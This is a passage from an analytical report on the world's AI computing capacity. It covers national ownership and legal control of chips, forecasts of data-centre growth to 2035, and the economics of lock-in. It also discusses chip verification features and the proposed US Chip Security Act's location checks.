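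Chinese companies also rent compute on a large scale. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity in China and rents nearly all of it, according to Everlyn and colleagues. They expect Chinese hyperscalers' leases abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, reaching almost 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW now. The same companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds. Neither the 5% nor the 10% includes any of this. Every 220,000 H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad adds one percentage point to the share of the end-2025 stock that they can use.

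A chip's user and the model they run on it may also come from different countries. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Anyone who rents an American GPU can run a Chinese open-weight model on it.

### Whose law can cut them off

The United States has by far the widest legal reach over AI compute, because it can block new sales of American-designed chips to almost anyone. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, all of which are American except Huawei. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, and many of their chips are Nvidia's, so American companies must have designed about 95% or more of the world's AI compute.

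A country keeps the chips it already has when a sales ban begins, so the ban takes full effect only as those chips wear out or become obsolete. But a government can cut off rented compute immediately by ordering a cloud company to drop a customer. For now, US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips outside China, subject to restrictions on their use and checks against sanctions lists.

Taiwan could become a second check, alongside the United States, on exports of advanced AI chips to China. In June 2026 its government was considering much tougher limits on these exports, according to *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026). Nearly all advanced chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so such a law could stop shipments that American officials miss.

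Other countries have narrower influence, and its form depends on whether they have the companies or the factories. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a company based there supplies that element, and a territorial position if the work takes place on its soil. Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions and one territorial one. Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including chip assembly and testing.

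A government in Switzerland's position can regulate what its companies sell and to whom, but their factories may be abroad and under another government's law. Vietnam can grant or refuse permits, inspect plants and set conditions for their power supply, but it has much less say over what the foreign owners make there or where they build next. Similarly, Norway can regulate or even close the Nscale site, but it cannot make Nvidia supply the next generation of chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position amounts to government control.

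These counts measure how many parts of the chain a country takes part in, not how much the chain depends on it. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines would count as one position for the Netherlands, the same as a minor supplier of an easily replaced product. Governments also often overlook what they have. Across 117 policy documents, a third of all references concerned four elements, including public subsidies and datasets, and a third of the elements never appeared.

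### How large an error should a planner assume?

| Measure | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI, customs records |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | over 71% | just over 5% | Epoch AI, chip sales |
| The same, with smuggled chips | not estimated | 7–13% | calculation from Epoch AI |
| Known AI clusters, mid-2025 | 69% | 18% | Federal Reserve |
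| All data centres in GW, end of 2026 | about 50% | about 22% | Everlyn and colleagues |

A planner can assume that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, give or take about six percentage points, which covers both the cluster count and the latest customs figures. For Chinese-owned compute, a planner can use 8.5%, with a factor of 1.5 in either direction, or about 6% to 13%. A range for the compute Chinese companies can use should extend higher, because they also rent compute abroad. A range for the work the chips do should extend lower, because Huawei's may fall short of their rated speed in practice.

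Estimates for single companies are also uncertain. The interval is roughly 20% either way for Google's TPUs, but about 40% below to 60% above the estimate for the compute that some AI developers use. Smaller countries have no comparable published intervals. A government that estimates its compute from one customs code could be wrong by a factor of almost four, so it would do better to ask the operators of its own data centres.

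Absolute numbers also go out of date within months. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That equals about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

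## How much AI compute could exist by 2030 and 2035?

At the start of 2026 the world had about 30 GW of AI data centres. A defensible range for the end of 2030 is 80 to 370 GW, with a middle estimate near 210 GW. For the end of 2035 the range is 120 to 700 GW, with a middle estimate near 330 GW. The top of each range is set by how many chips factories can produce. How much capacity is built within that limit depends mostly on how much investors keep spending.

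### Extrapolating the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that recent growth continues. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

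If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock soon grows at about the same rate. Starting from the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025:

- end of 2030: 22 million × 2.5^5 ≈ 2.1 billion H100e
- end of 2035: 22 million × 2.5^10 ≈ 210 billion H100e

Power grows more slowly than compute, because leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Dividing compute growth of 2.5-fold a year by 1.4 gives power growth of 1.79-fold a year, which turns 30 GW into 545 GW in 2030 and 9,900 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF (2026), an energy research firm, reports that data centres used 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 1.9% of the world's electricity. That puts world use at about 26,000 TWh a year, an average of 3,000 GW. AI cannot draw three times that by 2035, so the trend cannot continue until then.

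This growth trend would probably end before 2030. Continuing it would mean adding 240 GW worldwide in 2030 alone, which would cost about $9 trillion if a gigawatt still costs $38 billion.

The result also depends heavily on which years the trend covers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which Emberson describes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, higher than 2.5-fold because it included the surge of 2023. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth produces four times as much compute as 2.5-fold annual growth.

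### Counting the machines that make the chips

A second kind of forecast starts from the factories. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the supply of EUV lithography machines as its main check. The calculation has four steps:

1. The world starts 2026 with about 30 GW of AI data centres.
2. Growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on chip supply. This gives about 370 GW by 2031.
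3. By then about 700 EUV machines are at work, an estimate that builds on work by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. In theory, the world's machines could make chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031.
4. If half of that capacity goes to AI, the limit is 390 to 430 GW, so 370 GW is possible.

The 370 GW figure comes from the second step, a judgement about how fast growth will slow. The EUV machines show only that 370 GW is physically possible.

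Reported power use supports the starting point. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power draw of 15 million H100e at over 10 GW. Scaling that to 22 million H100e, at 1.74 watts of IT load per watt of chip power, gives about 26 GW, or just over 30 GW with cooling.

The slowdown is much less certain. If annual growth falls from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold over five years, by the same proportion each year, capacity rises from 30 GW to 376 GW, almost exactly the published figure. If growth stays at 2.2-fold for a second year before falling to 1.25-fold by the fifth, capacity reaches about 500 GW, which is above the limit in the fourth step.

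Europe 2031 calls a 50% share of the world's EUV capacity for AI conservative, but meeting the forecast may take all of it. Adding 340 GW would take 39% to 44% of EUV capacity if every chip stayed in service. If owners replace everything installed before 2027 (about 66 GW) by 2031, factories must make roughly 406 GW of chips, which would take 47% to 52%. Makers of phones, laptops and memory, including HBM, also need EUV machines. But Huawei's chips come from factories that have no EUV machines, so China's own production would add to what EUV capacity allows.

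In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose work Europe 2031 builds on, forecast 435 GW by 2030. The *Compute Forecast* published with its AI 2027 scenario started from a stock of 10 million H100e and projected 2.25-fold growth a year, 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. That implies 22.5 million after one year, close to the 22 million that Epoch AI's data imply for the end of 2025. But one accurate year is weak support for a forecast to 2030, and according to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project itself now expects slower growth.

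### Memory, packaging and electricity

HBM supply is the tightest limit on AI compute for the next two years. The IEA expects the present shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Plants that memory makers begin building in response will not open until around 2030. The shortage therefore lowers forecasts of AI compute for 2027 and 2028 much more than for 2035.

Advanced packaging looks easier to expand. The only recent capacity figure comes from VoxBooster, a web compilation of industry statistics, which cites the trade press. It gives 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process. The compilation's figure for hyperscaler spending in 2026 is little more than half of what the companies now plan, so some of its numbers are probably old. Take 130,000 wafers a month, and assume that each wafer holds about 15 chips the size of Nvidia's Blackwell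 and that each chip needs about 2 kilowatts of IT load:

130,000 × 12 × 15 × 2 kW ≈ 47 GW a year

This figure is on the high side because some chips are faulty and others draw less power. Europe 2031's forecast requires nearly 70 GW a year on average, including replacements. TSMC and its competitors would have to expand packaging by about half, a modest increase over five years.

A shortage of electricity may leave some finished chips unused. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts that energy constraints will leave US data-centre construction between 2023 and 2033 63 GW short of the 207 GW implied by expected chip sales. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centres in a year, so much of the growth depends on gas plants built at the data centres.

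Inexperience adds to the risk of delay. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52, totalling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data centre. The forecast already allows for some of this risk, since BloombergNEF does not expect every announced project to open.

### Can anyone pay for it?

Until this year, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI compared this operating cash flow with capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. From mid-2023 to early 2026, cash flow grew 23% a year and capital spending grew 70% a year. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

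The four largest cloud companies together spent $25 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter, according to the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a shortfall for the five biggest technology companies too. Epoch AI's trend lines suggested that Meta's spending would not exceed its operating cash flow until late 2027, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it already has. Microsoft's operations still bring in enough to cover its spending. All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its life.

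Capital spending has not slowed yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion in spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

The companies are now raising money through debt, new shares and large leases (FactSet, 2026). Arete Research, a London firm, projects a $600 billion gap (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The build-out therefore depends on whether lenders and shareholders remain willing to fund it. Meta's share price fell sharply in October after earnings that at first looked strong, and Phillips reads this as a sign that investors are growing wary of data-centre spending.

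Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that financial analysts expect hyperscalers to spend $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, for a five-year total of $5.4 trillion. If hyperscalers keep their 71% share of the world's AI compute, and other owners spend in proportion, worldwide spending would total about $7.6 trillion.

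To turn this into gigawatts, take Epoch AI's cost of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building and utility works. Assume that all the money goes to AI and that servers last five years, so that owners must buy every server in use at the end of 2030 between 2026 and 2030. They need new buildings only for capacity beyond today's 30 GW. If K is the capacity at the end of 2030, in gigawatts, and the amounts are in billions of dollars:

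- 26 × K + 12 × (K − 30) = 7,600
- K ≈ 210 GW

By the same method, 370 GW would cost nearly $14 trillion, almost twice what analysts expect. The assumed cost per gigawatt may be somewhat too high, since Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle at $35 billion for 1.1 GW of power capacity, or $32 billion per gigawatt.

Analysts' forecasts have also been far too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Their forecasts may be flat after 2027 only because few of them model those years in detail. But Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that faster growth in compute would require dramatic economic changes. Companies can increase their spending several-fold only if AI earns enough to justify it.

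### Why do energy agencies expect so much less?

The IEA's April 2026 projections have data-centre electricity use doubling from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. AI-focused data centres triple their use to 465 TWh of the 2030 total, Enlit World reports. For 2035, *Energy demand from AI*, from the IEA's 2025 report, projects about 1,200 TWh in the base case, about 700 TWh in the lowest case (Headwinds) and about 1,700 TWh in the highest (Lift-Off). The 2026 update lowered Lift-Off for the next few years because of physical constraints, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, but the IEA says use could follow a higher path after 2030, once investments in chip and energy equipment plants pay off. *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), a newer IEA outlook, came out in November, so the April figures may no longer be the agency's latest.

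These numbers are in energy, while AI forecasters count capacity. BloombergNEF's figures for 2025 allow a conversion, because it reports both 84 GW of capacity and 500 TWh of use. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 500 TWh is an average of 57 GW, so data centres ran at about 68% of capacity. On that basis:

- AI-focused data centres in 2025: 155 TWh ≈ 18 GW on average ≈ 26 GW of capacity
- AI-focused data centres in 2030: 465 TWh ≈ 53 GW on average ≈ 78 GW of capacity

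The IEA and Europe 2031 give similar figures for the present (26 and 30 GW). The IEA's figure grows threefold by 2030, while Europe 2031's grows about twelvefold by 2031.

The gap exists partly because energy agencies start from power lines, turbines and building projects, and discount whatever the energy system cannot deliver. AI forecasters start from chips and assume that someone will find the power. BloombergNEF has made US forecasts both ways, and its chip-based figure for 2033 is about 1.4 times its energy-based one. That difference is large, but far too small on its own to explain a fourfold gap.

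The rest comes from different expectations of demand, and the IEA's look too cautious. Reaching 78 GW by the end of 2030 would cost about $530 billion a year worldwide, but four companies alone plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud services, and some AI chips run in data centres that the IEA classes as conventional. Even so, investment would probably have to fall soon for the IEA's projection to be right.

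Readers also compare figures that cover different things. BloombergNEF's often-quoted forecast that data-centre demand will reach 106 GW by 2035 covers only the United States. It comes from *AI and the Power Grid*, a report on US electricity, and Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) identifies it as a US figure. It would make little sense as a world figure, since the world already had 84 GW in 2025.

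It is also out of date. In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its US forecast for 2035 to 194 GW, 2.5 times its April 2025 forecast of about 78 GW. The IEA's base case for the whole world in 2035 needs only about 200 GW at 68% use.

BloombergNEF's press release on its world forecast puts data-centre demand at 1,114 TWh, or 3.6% of total demand, "by 2050", but the same sentence says that data centres will use a tenth of the world's electricity. Both shares cannot be right for the same year. BloombergNEF expects total demand to grow 29% by 2035, and at that pace 1,114 TWh would be 3.6% of the total in the early 2030s, so the figure probably belongs to that period.

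Even counts of existing data centres differ. For the United States in 2025, BloombergNEF reports 47 GW and S&P Global reports 64 GW. S&P Global's figure is higher partly because it includes crypto-mining. Published US forecasts for 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW, according to Utility Dive.

### A range for 2035

Few forecasters go beyond 2031. The US Energy Information Administration generally publishes detailed projections only two or three years ahead, as Utility Dive notes, and the analysts' consensus on hyperscaler spending ends in 2030. Forecasters who count building projects have none to count for the later years. BloombergNEF expects developers other than the hyperscalers to own 138 GW of US capacity in 2035, and finds that these developers take 8.4 years from the start of planning to completion. At that pace, a site must enter planning by early 2027 to open in 2035, though timelines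 are shortening.

Small differences in growth rates also compound. Over ten years, compute that grows 1.5-fold a year increases 58-fold, while compute that doubles every year increases about 1,000-fold. The amount of compute in 2035 depends too on how capable AI has become by then, since much more capable systems would earn more money and might design better chips.

The three cases below use the same cost model as before, with five-year server lives and constant prices per gigawatt. They assume that chip efficiency improves by 30%, 40% or 50% a year.

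| Case | AI capacity, end of 2030 | AI capacity, end of 2035 | World spending, 2031–2035 | Compute, end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 GW | 120 GW | $0.7 trillion a year | 1.2 billion H100e |
| Middle | 210 GW | 330 GW | $2 trillion a year | 7 billion H100e |
| High | 370 GW | 700 GW | $4.4 trillion a year | 30 billion H100e |

The low case follows the IEA's base case and assumes that all growth in data-centre electricity use after 2030 comes from AI. It requires no more money in the early 2030s than four companies are spending now, so it implies that investors will be much less enthusiastic than they are today.

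In the middle case, capacity follows the analysts' consensus to 2030, and spending then rises to $2 trillion a year. BloombergNEF's chip-based forecast is close to this case, with up to 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033.

The high case reaches Europe 2031's 370 GW by the end of 2030, after which the supply of EUV machines limits growth. If the world has an average of 500 machines from 2026 to 2031, those six years provide 3,000 machine-years to make about 825 GW of chips, or about 0.275 GW per machine each year. At that rate, 700 machines with half their capacity used for AI could supply about 95 GW a year and sustain a stock of roughly 480 GW. Reaching 700 GW would take about 1,000 machines by 2035, with 60% of their capacity making AI chips. At 68% use, 700 GW of data centres would consume about 12% of the world's electricity.

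In all three cases, compute grows more slowly than the current rate of 2.5-fold a year. It grows about 1.5-fold a year in the low case, 1.8-fold in the middle case and just over twofold in the high case. The middle case is very sensitive to spending after 2030. At $3 trillion a year instead of $2 trillion, capacity in 2035 would be about 460 GW, close to the EUV limit.

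## What would lock in a country's position, and what would not?

If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its present rate, the chips running at the end of 2026 will provide less than 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030. A country that leads today therefore has to keep buying chips to stay ahead, and a country with few chips can catch up within years if someone will sell to it. Lock-in, where early investments make it very expensive or slow to change position later, is more likely to come from things that outlast any one generation of chips, such as the software that developers have learned to use.

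### How a small early lead can become permanent

Economists explain lock-in by increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge if many connecting railways use the same one. W. Brian Arthur worked out the theory in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

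This example of the model uses invented numbers. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, and each sale of a technology makes it worth one point more to all later buyers. At first everyone buys their favourite, but chance eventually puts one technology, say B, more than 10 sales ahead. From then on even the buyers who prefer A choose B, so its lead can only grow. Once B is 50 sales ahead, a government would have to pay each buyer who prefers A more than 40 points to choose it, and that amount rises with every further sale of B.

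Arthur concluded that the winning technology is hard to predict, may not be the better one, and is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, because people prefer to buy what they think others will buy.

Paul David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard is the other founding work on path dependence, the idea that an outcome can depend on the order of past events. David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew them. Retraining was expensive, so the layout long outlasted the mechanical typewriters it was designed for.

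Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990. They found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster, and noted that its inventor had probably been involved in the navy trial that favoured it. They also had a broader criticism of the term "lock-in", which in this literature has to mean being stuck with something worse than an available alternative, as an entry on FindLaw explains. They consider such cases rare, because anyone who sees a better alternative can make money by helping others switch.

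The criticism is stronger against claims of waste than against claims of persistence, and a government may care about a rival's lead whether or not that lead is good for the world economy. But the criticism does rule out the common inference that a long lead proves lock-in. A country may have led for twenty years only because it invested well every year, in which case it would lose its lead if it stopped. Proving lock-in requires showing that a rival with the same money and skill could not take over.

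### When waiting is worth more than building

Arthur's theory gives governments a reason to invest early, but *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard work on real options by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, gives them a reason to wait. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. It has value when the investment is hard to reverse and waiting brings information.

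Suppose a substation costs $100 million and nobody would buy it second-hand. It will be worth $180 million if local demand for AI grows and $60 million if it doesn't, with equal odds, and the government will know which within a year. At a discount rate of 10%:

- build now: 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = $20 million
- wait, and build only if demand grows: 0.5 × (180 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $36 million

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the substation today, because $20 million is more than zero, and would miss the better choice.

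If customers would go elsewhere during a delay, reducing the substation's value in the good case to $140 million, waiting would yield only $18 million and the government should build now. Waiting also loses most of its advantage if the government could resell the substation for $90 million, since building now would then yield $35 million. The best choice may be to buy the option to build later by spending $5 million today on land and permits. If this kept customers from leaving during the delay, waiting would yield about $31 million after that expense.

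### Three tests for an asset

Together these theories suggest three questions about any asset that is supposed to secure a country's position:

1. **How long does it last?** The useful life matters, and so does the growth of the world's stock, which can make an asset insignificant before it wears out.
2. **How hard is it to copy?** If a rival can buy the same thing within two years, the asset gives at most a two-year lead.
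3. **Does holding it make the next investment easier?** This is Arthur's mechanism, and it can preserve a position after the original asset has gone.

A long-lived asset that anyone can copy commits its owner for years without holding back rivals. It can still be a good investment, but mistakes with such assets last longest. A short-lived asset can support a lasting position if each purchase makes the next one more attractive. For example, code written for one generation of a company's chips usually runs on the next.

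### How quickly a lead in chips disappears

AI chips do badly on the first test. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2026 shrinks to a small part of the total within four years:

1 ÷ 2.5^4 ≈ 2.6%

The slower forecast by Europe 2031 gives a larger share. On that forecast, the world has about 66 GW at the end of 2026 and 370 GW by 2031:

66 ÷ 370 ≈ 18%

That figure is a share of electrical power. Later chips will do more work per watt, so if efficiency improves by 40% a year, the same chips provide at most about 8% of the computing speed. Both calculations assume that every chip from 2026 is still running in 2030, though owners usually replace chips after three to six years.

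Under the faster trend, a country that has 10% of the world's chips at the end of 2026 and buys no more would have about 0.25% by the end of 2030. A country that has none at the end of 2026 but then takes 10% of all new chips would have 9.7% of the stock by then, almost as much as if it had also started with 10%.

Europe 2031 puts Europe's present share of the world's AI capacity at roughly 5% and describes a future in which it reaches 15% by 2031. To get there on the slower forecast, Europe would need about 17% of the capacity that the world adds after 2026, compared with 18% if it had no AI data centres today. Its existing capacity lowers that requirement by only about one percentage point, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what Europe can buy, power and house from now on.

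A country's share of computing capacity will shrink more slowly once total capacity grows more slowly. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. At that rate, today's stock of chips would still provide 41% of total capacity after four years, if owners kept it running. A country that can afford only one large purchase would therefore hold its share for longer by buying once growth has slowed than by buying now, but it would have to do without the compute until then.

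### Does an early lead in AI compound?

A more serious argument for buying early is that a country with more compute can build better AI, earn more from it, and use the money and the AI to build the next generation. Europe 2031 makes a version of this argument and adds that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. If this is right, the chips would pass the third test even though each one soon becomes obsolete.

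For now, a lead in compute seems to compound only weakly. If a leader's compute grew 2.5-fold a year and a rival's grew 2.2-fold, the leader's relative advantage would take a little over five years to double, and a doubling of training compute is equivalent to only about four months of progress. Followers also learn from the leader. But if AI research reaches the point where progress sustains its own acceleration, a lead held then could grow much faster than any lead has so far.

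In memory chips, leaders with money and experience have still lost their position. Intel dominated the early market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, after launching its first successful chip in 1970. Japanese companies had overtaken the Americans by the mid-1980s, and Intel left the business in 1985. South Korea's Samsung took the lead in the early 1990s, and Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012.

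Revenue and experience helped each leader build the next generation to some extent. But DRAM is a standard product, so a computer maker can switch suppliers at little cost, and every generation needs new factories. A rival willing to invest through a slump could therefore enter the market. Samsung then led for about three decades, until SK Hynix, also South Korean, passed it in DRAM revenue in early 2025. Samsung's long lead shows that a leader can renew its position many times if it invests enormously in each generation.

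Optical fibre lasts much longer than a memory chip, but it did not protect its first owners from losses. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more of it than anyone needed, expecting internet traffic to double every few months. New equipment made the glut worse by multiplying the data each strand could carry. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002. A state-owned Singaporean company later bought a majority stake in it for $250 million.

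After the telecom crash of the early 2000s, the surplus fibre-optic cables carried the next decade's traffic under new owners. Countries with plenty of fibre kept the benefit even though investors lost their money. An AI bust would leave less behind, because most of the money goes on equipment that would be obsolete within a few years. The buildings and grid connections would survive, though foreigners might own them.

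CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, is the best example of a compounding advantage. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, credit it with more than fifteen years of refinement, a large user base and close integration with the tools AI developers use. More users lead to more libraries and bug fixes, which attract more users, as in Arthur's model. Huawei introduced its alternative, CANN, only in 2019, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code.

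The lock-in effect of software was visible in the hardware Chinese developers used. Of 130 language models in Blablová and Rahman's data from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, though this partly reflects the shortage of Chinese chips. By mid-2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training, which suggests that the software is easier to replace for running models than for training them.

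CUDA's hold also has limits. Google runs its own chips on its own software, so a large enough buyer can afford to leave. Export controls have pushed Chinese companies away from CUDA too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 90% before the controls to 50%. In Arthur's model, a small subsidy fails because buyers can still choose the leader. A sales ban removes that choice, and every developer who then moves to CANN makes it slightly better for the next one. The United States therefore weakens this form of lock-in when it restricts chip exports, whatever else it gains.

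### Building safety features into new chips

The rapid turnover that weakens a lead in chips would help a government that wants to change what chips can do. Suppose that from a given date every new AI chip in the world had to carry a feature for checking where it is or how its owner uses it. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, chips with the feature would make up 84% of the world's compute two years later:

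1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^2 = 0.84

The same rule would take longer to work if the market grew more slowly. If capacity grew 1.25-fold a year, chips covered by the rule would make up 36% of the stock after two years, measured in gigawatts. They would provide about two thirds of its computing speed if efficiency still improved by 40% a year. Replacing old chips would raise both figures.

Security features built into chips would matter most if governments later agreed to limit AI development and needed proof that others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that help verify their owner's compliance. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing protects data while the chip works on it. Together they could let chips keep trustworthy records of their activity for confidential analysis. Some of these features are already common,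 but they would have to be unusually secure, and owners might have to replace chips that fell short.

Engineers would need to start work on verification hardware long before any agreement that relies on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for them to make up the stock of chips in use. If governments reached an agreement in 2030 and only then began designing new chips, they might not be able to rely on them until 2035.

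This is a real option in Dixit and Pindyck's sense, since governments would pay for the features now and decide later whether to use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, makes a similar argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development on demand. The institute favours an eventual halt, but argues that people who disagree should still want to be able to stop.

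A mechanism that lets a government monitor chips abroad carries risks even before anyone uses it. Customers who distrust such chips may buy from another supplier, and whoever controls the mechanism could abuse it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of a bad political lock-in as medium even under its own preferred plan.

Even when a high share of chips is covered, the number of uncovered chips can be large. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, a rule that took effect at the end of 2027 would leave about 137 million H100e without the feature, and each further year of delay would make that number 2.5 times as large. One percent of the 137 million would be 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Better algorithms would let the owners of uncovered chips do more with them every year until the chips wore out.

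### Location checks in the United States

Congress is considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require location checks on exported AI chips to catch smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed it and two other chip export bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has since backed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

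The annual defence bill that House Republicans released on 8 December would add requirements for companies to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on the bill within days, but it is not yet law.

An earlier version shows how limited such a rule could be. The text Huizenga submitted in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule, whereas the original Senate bill allowed 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements by a trusted operator or electronic "pings", and the department could accept other reliable methods.

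In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is hard for a chip to fake being close because it can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since network congestion may have caused the delay.

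Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes. It also does not extend the checks to chips inside the United States, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to it. About 78% of new AI compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026. If that continues, the rule would cover at most 22% of new chips, or about 18% of the world's compute after two years. This limit matters less for catching smugglers, who mostly work with exported chips, than for verifying a future agreement that would also have to bind American companies.

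The department would have two years to assess stronger features and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, those requirements might not come until the end of 2030. By then, the world's stock would be 39 times as large as now if it kept growing at the present rate. The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

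The chip industry's main objection is that chip-tracking technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

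On 30 November, Nvidia began requiring "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines server data with measurements of communication delays and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all 100,000 were as powerful as Nvidia's newest, they would equal only about 4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Location checks clearly can work, but nobody has yet run them across most of the world's chips.

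The security objection is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. That answers concerns about feasibility better than concerns about security, because a system that communicates with millions of chips would be an attractive target even if its software were simple.

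*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cautiously supports location checks. It finds that they would cost a feasible but "non-trivial" amount, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that they also have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends a central ping system run by a certified third party, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections are needed because a chip that stops responding may be in China, but may also be broken or switched off.

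## Can a country build its own supply of AI chips?

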